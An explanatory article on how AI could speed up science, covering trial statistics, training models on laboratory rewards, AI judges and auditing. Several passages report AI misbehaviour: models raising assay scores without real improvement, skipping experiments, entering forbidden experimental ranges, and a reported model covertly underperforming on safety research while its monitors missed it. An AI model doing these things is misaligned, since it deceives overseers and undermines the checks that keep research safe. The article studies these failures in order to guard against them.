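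Andrew Beam, the chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, a start-up that builds AI for scientific reasoning, agrees that ideas are important. He told Scientific American that most discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize "are not throughput-limited; they are intelligence-limited", and that brute force leads only to slightly better drugs. The history of fast materials synthesis supports his view: making many more samples did not bring a proportional increase in discoveries. John Gregoire, who described that history, now works at Lila.

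However, Amodei and Beam are reasoning from ideas that succeeded. Researchers also had many clever ideas that failed in the laboratory, and it may have been impossible to tell which would succeed before testing them. A lack of insight also doesn't account for all of the 25 years before CRISPR gene editing, since that period included experiments that showed how the bacterial system works.

Kelly takes nearly the opposite view to Beam, arguing that GPT-5 did well at Ginkgo because it could run so many experiments, and that AI scientists could outperform people even without being smarter. Both have a commercial interest, since Beam's company builds scientific reasoning models and Kelly's sells robots.

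Others expect physical tests to limit how fast research can go. Hebenstreit's experts pointed to delays that no AI can remove, such as taking blood from 200 people or waiting three months to see the effect of a treatment. Hur and Lee argue that where experiments are slow and valuable, the physical experiment has already replaced AI's thinking time as the main limit. Liang adds that even if AI designed a perfect drug in seconds, the clinical trials would still take years.

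Amodei accepts that experiments have a minimum duration, so he doubts that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year. The disagreement is therefore about how many slow tests a discovery needs. About one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials is approved, so companies test about ten for each success. If AI could choose candidates well enough that half were approved, companies would need to test only two. Each trial would take as long as before, but the same money and patients could produce about five times as many approved drugs.

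Better drugs could also make trials smaller. To have 80 percent power at the usual 5 percent threshold, a simple trial that compares two groups needs about

patients per group = 16 × (spread between patients / effect of the drug)²

A drug whose effect is a fifth of the spread in patients' outcomes needs about 400 patients per group, while one with four times that effect needs 25. This supports Amodei's argument that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months, and thinks about a year per drug would be fast enough for the forecast.

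A year is plausible for a treatment that works quickly, but not for one that is supposed to prevent dementia decades later. When each trial has to build on the results of the last, a project could make five to ten attempts within Amodei's period if each took a year. It would not finish one if each took the 10 to 15 years that drug development usually takes in the United States. Amodei hopes that AI will find faster proxies, such as reliable measures of ageing, but researchers would first have to show that those proxies predict what happens to patients.

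So far, reported gains for whole projects are modest. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a company that took 18 months to find a drug candidate for lung scarring, instead of the usual five or six years. According to Scientific American, Roche says AI helped it develop a cancer drug candidate 25 percent faster. Neither figure includes clinical trials. Lila claims in its own case study that it developed an experimental cell therapy for about 1 percent of what the leading effort cost.

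The pace will probably differ widely between fields. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that theoretical subjects will speed up first, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 fit that pattern. In chemistry and cell biology, where a test takes hours or days, better ideas and more robots should both help a lot. In medicine, AI may produce many more promising treatments within a few years, but most of the evidence from patients will come later.

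### Safety checks and regulation

Ethics approval could take longer than the rest of an AI-accelerated project unless AI speeds up approval too. Hebenstreit and colleagues report that approval takes 50 to 138 days on average, depending on the process. Their fastest scenario shortens a three-year project to 3.6 months, or about 110 days, but assumes that AI makes approval 100 times faster. Four of the seven experts who answered that question found this plausible.

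Much of this time is spent waiting in a queue. The same is true of peer review, which one study found took 17 weeks, although reviewers spent only about six hours on each round. Software could check forms and flag missing information immediately, leaving ethics committees more time for difficult cases. Hebenstreit and colleagues still expect people to make the final decision.

Cloud laboratories also need to screen what customers order. Ginkgo Cloud Lab's website already includes instructions that let AI agents place orders. Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, warned in NPR's report that AI could let people with little scientific training run experiments with questionable goals, and that governments need rules well before a disaster. Endy and colleagues have described how someone could use AI to mass-produce viruses.

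Screening can become a bottleneck if it relies on experts. If software flags 1 percent of orders and an expert needs an hour to review each flagged order, a laboratory with 100 orders a day would need one hour of review a day, but one with 10,000 would need 100 hours, or more than 12 full-time reviewers. The software could flag fewer orders, but it might then miss a dangerous one. It would be more practical to approve common, harmless protocols in advance and save expert review for new organisms, toxins and unusual DNA sequences.

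Reformers could remove some of the delays in clinical trials. Amodei blames part of the slowness on bureaucracy, and argues that regulators should have approved the COVID-19 vaccines in about two months. Recursion claims, according to MarketBeat, that its data methods raise enrolment rates by 30 to 60 percent, which would shorten a year of recruitment to between seven and a half and nine months. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* also suggests that AI could find suitable patients in medical records.

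But a faster trial of a very effective drug can leave safety questions open. If only 25 people take the drug, there is a 78 percent chance that none of them will have a side effect that affects one person in 100. About 3,000 people have to take the drug, however well it works, for there to be a 95 percent chance of at least one case of a side effect that affects one in 1,000.

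## Using laboratory results to train AI and to decide when to trust its judgment

Experiments are slow and expensive, which also limits how much AI can learn from them. Developers want to train models on laboratory results so that the models propose better experiments. They also want to compare the results with a model's predictions to find out which of its judgments no longer need testing.

### From a measurement to a reward

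Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scored well, and in a laboratory the score comes from an instrument. Suppose a model proposes four protein recipes, and the plate reader finds yields of 0.20, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.30 grams per litre. A common method compares each reward with the batch average, here 0.25:

advantage = reward − average reward of the batch

The advantages are −0.05, −0.01, +0.01 and +0.05. Software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output:

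new parameters = old parameters + step size × average of (advantage × direction that makes the proposal more likely)

Recipes like the fourth become more likely, recipes like the first become less likely, and the model proposes a new batch.

A system can also learn from experiments without changing its parameters, as GPT-5 did from earlier results in the Ginkgo run. *Embodied Science Agents* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores the situation, plan and outcome of every experiment, including failures, and retrieves the most similar cases when it plans a new one. Over 15 rounds, the system and a Bayesian optimiser improved a treatment that removes dye from wastewater. The share of light passing through the treated water rose from 82 to 99.7 percent, which corresponds to 98.5 percent less leftover dye. Fifteen results are far too few to retrain a large model, so a memory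 is a sensible choice at this scale. But the optimiser may account for most of the improvement, since it chose the conditions.

### Why laboratory rewards are hard to learn from

Zitnik and colleagues describe the feedback from biomedical tests as sparse, delayed and noisy. Rewards in mathematics and code can also be sparse, because a model may fail a hard problem many times before solving it, but each new attempt takes very few resources.

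A recent protein-design project by Anthropic illustrates how sparse laboratory rewards can be. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026) that Claude generated 318,000 designs in 64 hours, that 211 of them went to the laboratory after screening, and that 17 bound their target well enough to pass. At that success rate of 8 percent, about half of all batches of eight proposals would contain no success. Every reward in such a batch is zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. If one proposal in 1,000 succeeded, more than 99 percent of batches would contain no success. A graded reward, such as how strongly each protein binds, would help because near misses would score higher than complete failures.

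A model can also learn more from a failure by analysing it. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model makes an attempt, receives feedback, writes a reflection on what went wrong and tries again. Training then reinforces successful second attempts. This improved performance by up to 81 percent in complex multi-step environments. Those environments ran on a computer, though, and in a laboratory every second attempt would need another experiment.

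Slow laboratory tests hold up training because each update should use results from the current model. If a test takes one minute, 1,000 updates in a row take about 17 hours. If a test takes 20 hours, like the protein reactions in the GPT-5 run, the same 1,000 updates take more than two years.

Noise can cause training to reward the wrong proposal. With the GPT-5 run's standard error of about 12 percent, a recipe that is truly 10 percent better than another will score lower about one time in five. Reducing that to one time in 100 would take about 32 wells per recipe instead of four. Random errors tend to cancel out over many batches, but a systematic error pushes the model in the same wrong direction every time.

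The 4,079 physical experiments in the benchmark AI Scientists' Last Exam averaged 11 minutes each, partly because the organisers chose tasks with quick feedback. At that rate, 100,000 attempts on one machine would take more than two years. Developers therefore look for faster substitutes. AI Scientists' Last Exam gives each laboratory a digital twin, a simulation in which models can practise before using real equipment. The real results are then used to correct the simulation.

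*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses predictions instead of experiments to train a model that proposes ways of improving language models. Testing each idea properly would require training a model, so a second model predicts how much the idea would help, based on records of past experiments, and that prediction determines the reward. Repeated proposals could receive high predictions without providing new information, so training ranks them below every valid proposal.

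### What Lila and Periodic Labs have shown

Two well-funded companies want to supply such rewards from real experiments. Lila Sciences' *LILA's ADVANCED AI* calls the company's automated laboratories "the world's largest verifier for science" and says they provide the reward signal its model needs to learn. Periodic Labs has a similar plan for physics and chemistry. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*, the company believes the scientific literature contains too little good experimental data to train such models. Its main goal is a high-temperature superconductor, which conducts electricity without resistance and needs less extreme cooling than most superconductors. eWeek's *AI Scientists Just Got $300M and a Robot Army* reports that Periodic is already helping semiconductor manufacturers with heat problems.

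In *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Frontier Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal (2026), who works on reinforcement learning at Periodic, lists both intelligence and high-throughput autonomous laboratories as the bottlenecks in the physical sciences.

There is still little published evidence. In *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) note that several of the best-funded efforts had released little peer-reviewed validation by July 2026, citing Lila and Periodic. They put Lila's funding at roughly half a billion dollars and Periodic's first round at $300 million. Customers are still interested. On December 1, Newsroom America carried Amazon's announcement that it would commit up to $100 million to a programme that uses Lila's AI and robots to test coolants, fuels, packaging and quantum materials.

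None of this shows that laboratory rewards made the models better scientists. The most direct test would be to give a model the same unfamiliar problems before and after such training, with the same amount of robot time. The problems need to be unfamiliar because a model can become good at one assay without learning much else. Smith and colleagues say the GPT-5 run produced almost 150,000 data points, enough to support reinforcement learning. That may be true for the green protein, but all 36,000 recipes were attempts at essentially one problem.

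### When a model satisfies the assay but not the aim

Training on a proxy can also make the proxy less reliable. Suppose that 5 percent of additives raise the protein yield by 20 percent, while 1 percent glow and double the brightness reading without producing any extra protein. The useful additives are five times as common, but a model rewarded for brightness gets much more reward from each glowing one, so training will steadily shift its proposals towards those. An error that affects 1 percent of random proposals can then affect most of the trained model's proposals. A false-positive rate measured before training may therefore be far too low afterwards.

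Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, measured a similar problem in optical experiments run by language models. In one task, the model shaped a laser beam. In another, it projected patterns onto an object to reconstruct its three-dimensional shape. The model could see a performance score, while the researchers separately compared its results with a reference it never saw. They counted how often a decision raised the score without improving the real result. They tested the same models with two kinds of feedback, either the score alone or the score together with separate checks of physical conditions, such as how much light fell outside the target area:

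| Instruction to the model | Score only | Score and physical checks |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the next valid action | 23.6% | 0.9% |
| Put an immediate rise in the score first | 39.0% | 1.9% |

In the beam task, the score could rise while light moved outside the target area, because the score did not fully count that light. In the shape task, the model could cover more of the object without obtaining more valid depth measurements.

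Reporting the checks separately also helped. In another comparison, 39.5 percent of decisions raised the score without real improvement when the model saw only the score. Adding one number that combined all the violations, from which the model could tell that something was wrong but not what to fix, reduced this to 11.6 percent. Showing each violation separately reduced it to 2.3 percent.

The models made these decisions in simulations and were not being trained on the score. Such training could make the problem worse, since it would reinforce whatever raised the score. The checks also worked partly because their designers knew which conditions the score left out, and designers can't write checks for flaws they haven't thought of.

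A second kind of measurement can catch some of those flaws if it doesn't fail in the same way as the first. Running a gel would catch the problem with the glowing additives. The wastewater experiment uses clear water as a proxy for clean water, but a dye can lose its colour while fragments of its molecules remain. A test for total organic carbon would detect those fragments.

If the second measurement becomes part of the reward, the model can learn to exploit its flaws too. A laboratory should therefore keep some confirmation runs out of training. If brightness rises by 40 percent over several updates while the gel yield in the held-back runs stays flat, the model is probably learning to make wells brighter without making more protein, and the developers should stop training and fix the reward. They also shouldn't keep using the same held-back results to choose between versions of the model,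 because the winning version may have been lucky on those runs.

Runs held back for testing should be complete batches. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, recommend this for splitting laboratory data into training and test sets. If wells from one plate end up in both sets, a model can score well by learning the peculiarities of that plate.

Simulated rewards also need confirmation on real equipment. Xu and colleagues finalized their procedures before trying them on physical instruments. In the beam task, the target spot width was 0.50 in units based on the limits of the optics. The chosen design produced a width of 0.59 in simulation and 0.67 on the real instrument.

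Rewarding a model for the right answer also doesn't ensure that it ran the experiment. According to the notes for an interview with Lila's leaders on the podcast Latent Space, the company's model sometimes skips the experiment and still gets the right answer. That is efficient if the model already had the information it needed, but if the answer was a guess, the reward will encourage guessing. The scoring should therefore also check that the experiment took place.

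### AI judges in place of tests

A language model can assess a proposed experiment in seconds. If its scores predicted laboratory results, they would save a lot of money. Smith and colleagues tested this during the GPT-5 run. In the first three rounds, a second language model was assigned the role of a senior scientist and scored each plate design and its justification. The best recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs. The team used no scores in rounds 4 and 5, and costs kept falling. The team could not establish whether high-scoring designs were better.

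The run was not a fair test of the AI judge, however. The team used the scores to choose which designs to run, so it may have tested too few low-scoring ones to reveal a difference. Each score also covered a whole plate of 78 recipes, whereas success depended on the best recipe. The cell extract improved in round 4, just as the scoring stopped. Running a random selection of designs would have given a much clearer answer.

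When a test would take months or has no agreed outcome, researchers sometimes compare the AI's judgment with that of experts instead. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) does this for proposals in AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores, and an AI has to pick the one the researchers preferred in each pair. In August 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another researcher. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the model's score is barely distinguishable from the 50 percent expected from guessing.

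The comparison favours people somewhat, because the benchmark includes only judgments that researchers felt strongly about. Before the discussions and this filtering, researchers agreed with each other 53 percent of the time. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither side had enough time to think, and estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions.

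More fundamentally, nobody carried out the proposals, so *TASTE* measures agreement with experts, not whether the research would have worked. A model could score 100 percent while sharing all the experts' mistakes. Forecasts of which SCORE studies would replicate could be checked against real outcomes. So can the answers in *Latent Mining*, a set of tasks in which an AI chooses the best edit to a piece of regulatory DNA and is graded against a hidden assay result. No agent solves more than 15 percent of them. The evidence agents see is informative but deliberately incomplete, and it leaves several edits plausible, so the low score doesn't show how well they would choose with fuller evidence.

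Even a weak judge can help choose what to test. If a laboratory can test only one proposal from each of 100 pairs, a judge that is right 60 percent of the time will pick the better one about 60 times, instead of the 50 expected by chance. But if the laboratory accepts the judge's verdicts without testing, it will be wrong about 40 times.

### How to audit a class of judgments

Before a laboratory replaces tests with an AI's judgment, it needs to measure how often that judgment is wrong. Suppose it wants an AI to decide whether an additive raises the yield of green protein by at least 10 percent in one type of cell extract. The AI records a probability for each of 10,000 additives. Then a person or a separate program draws a random sample for the robots to test. The sample must include additives the AI rejected, because otherwise the laboratory would never find the useful ones the AI missed.

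The laboratory can then measure calibration, which is how well the probabilities match the results. Of 100 additives to which the AI gave a 90 percent chance, about 90 should work, and anything from 84 to 96 would be consistent with good calibration. If only 75 work, the AI is overconfident, and the laboratory can treat its future 90 percent predictions as 75 percent. Calibration isn't enough, however. If 5 percent of additives work, an AI that gives every additive a 5 percent chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the laboratory choose which ones to test.

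For yes-or-no verdicts, the laboratory also needs an upper limit on the error rate. If a judge makes no errors in n random tests, the highest error rate e still compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence satisfies

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives e ≈ 3/n

So 300 tests without an error limit the error rate to about 1 percent, and a limit of 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 tests. Errors raise the limit:

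| Errors in 300 random tests | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 5.6% |

Demanding a perfect record would reject many good judges. One with a true error rate of 0.5 percent has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 300 tests without a mistake. A better test sets the acceptable error rate beforehand and uses a sample large enough to allow for a few errors.

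A low overall error rate can hide serious weaknesses. If 5 percent of additives work, a judge that rejects everything is right 95 percent of the time. A random sample of 300 would contain only about 15 useful additives, and even a judge that recognised all 15 could be missing up to 18 percent of useful additives overall. The laboratory should therefore sample accepted and rejected additives separately, taking particular care with the rejections. If the AI rejects 9,500 additives and tests of 300 chosen at random from these find none that work, up to 1 percent of the rejected additives could still work, which would be 95 of the roughly 500 useful additives in the collection.

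Errors in the assay make it harder to count the AI's mistakes. If the assay gives the wrong answer 5 percent of the time, an AI that is always right will appear to make about 15 mistakes in 300 tests. The laboratory should use another method to retest the cases where the AI and the assay disagree, and some where they agree. Agreement is especially weak evidence that the AI is right if it was trained on results from the same assay, because it may have learned to predict the assay's errors along with its correct results.

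These limits apply only to claims of the kind the laboratory sampled. An audit of additives for green protein doesn't show whether the AI can judge additives for an antibody. If the 300 tests cover several proteins, a protein with only 15 of them has its own limit of 18 percent, even if the AI made no errors. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* recommends pairing every supported claim with a stronger one that the evidence doesn't support. For this audit, the pair could be "this AI can judge additives for green protein in this extract" and "this AI can judge additives for other proteins". The laboratory can widen the AI's role one protein at a time, with a new sample for each. It should repeat the audit when it changes the model or the extract, and keep testing a few percent of routine judgments at random.

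Audits are most practical for cheap tests. If each test compares four samples containing an additive with four that lack it, 300 tests cost about $94,000 at Ginkgo's price of $39 per sample. At the cancer replication project's average of $30,500 per experiment, they would cost more than $9 million. Delegation saves money only if the AI will make many more than 300 judgments of the same kind, since the audit requires 300 tests. A robotic laboratory may screen that many additives in a day. No company runs 300 similar clinical trials, so this method can't justify letting an AI decide without a trial whether a drug works in patients.

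### Keeping the check independent

An audit is much less reliable if the AI being audited can influence it. In AI Scientists' Last Exam, the organisers told the models which experimental conditions were off limits. According to 机器之心, almost all the models still entered the forbidden ranges on the way to their targets, and none fully met the safety requirements. The models also compensated for drifting equipment but seldom asked for recalibration. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this. A model that behaves this way could pass an audit on ordinary tasks and still be unreliable on the most important ones.

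The simplest protection is to seal the predictions before the experiment. The laboratory can compute a cryptographic hash of the prediction file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and deposit the hash with an outside organisation. After the experiment, anyone with the file can recompute the hash and confirm that the predictions haven't changed. The laboratory should randomly choose which claims its robots will test only after sealing the predictions, so that the AI can't take more care over those claims.

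To blind the measurement, someone other than the proposing AI labels the samples with random codes and keeps the key until the analysis is complete. This prevents the software that decides which cells or wells to exclude from biasing the results toward the additives the AI expected to work. It would also reduce bias from human analysts, who may prefer certain additives themselves.

The laboratory also needs a record of what happened between the prediction and the result. Zhang and colleagues propose logging every measurement, proposal, safety decision, command and device response, along with its time and a link to the event that caused it. An auditor could then tell a bad proposal from one that the safety system blocked or a machine failed to carry out. The log has to record differences between the instruments' clocks, because messages may not arrive in the order the events happened. The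 team has built an early version of the control software but has not yet tested the whole system.

If each entry in such a log also includes the hash of the previous one, nobody can change an old entry without changing every later hash, and an outside copy of the latest hash would reveal the tampering. A hash can't show whether an entry was true to begin with, so the proposing AI should not be able to write to the log directly.

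An outside laboratory can catch some of those false readings by repeating only some of the audit's 300 tests with its own materials. If a systematic error affects one result in ten, 30 randomly chosen repeats have a 96 percent chance of including at least one affected result. The auditors should choose the 30 themselves and pay the outside laboratory the same whether or not its results agree.
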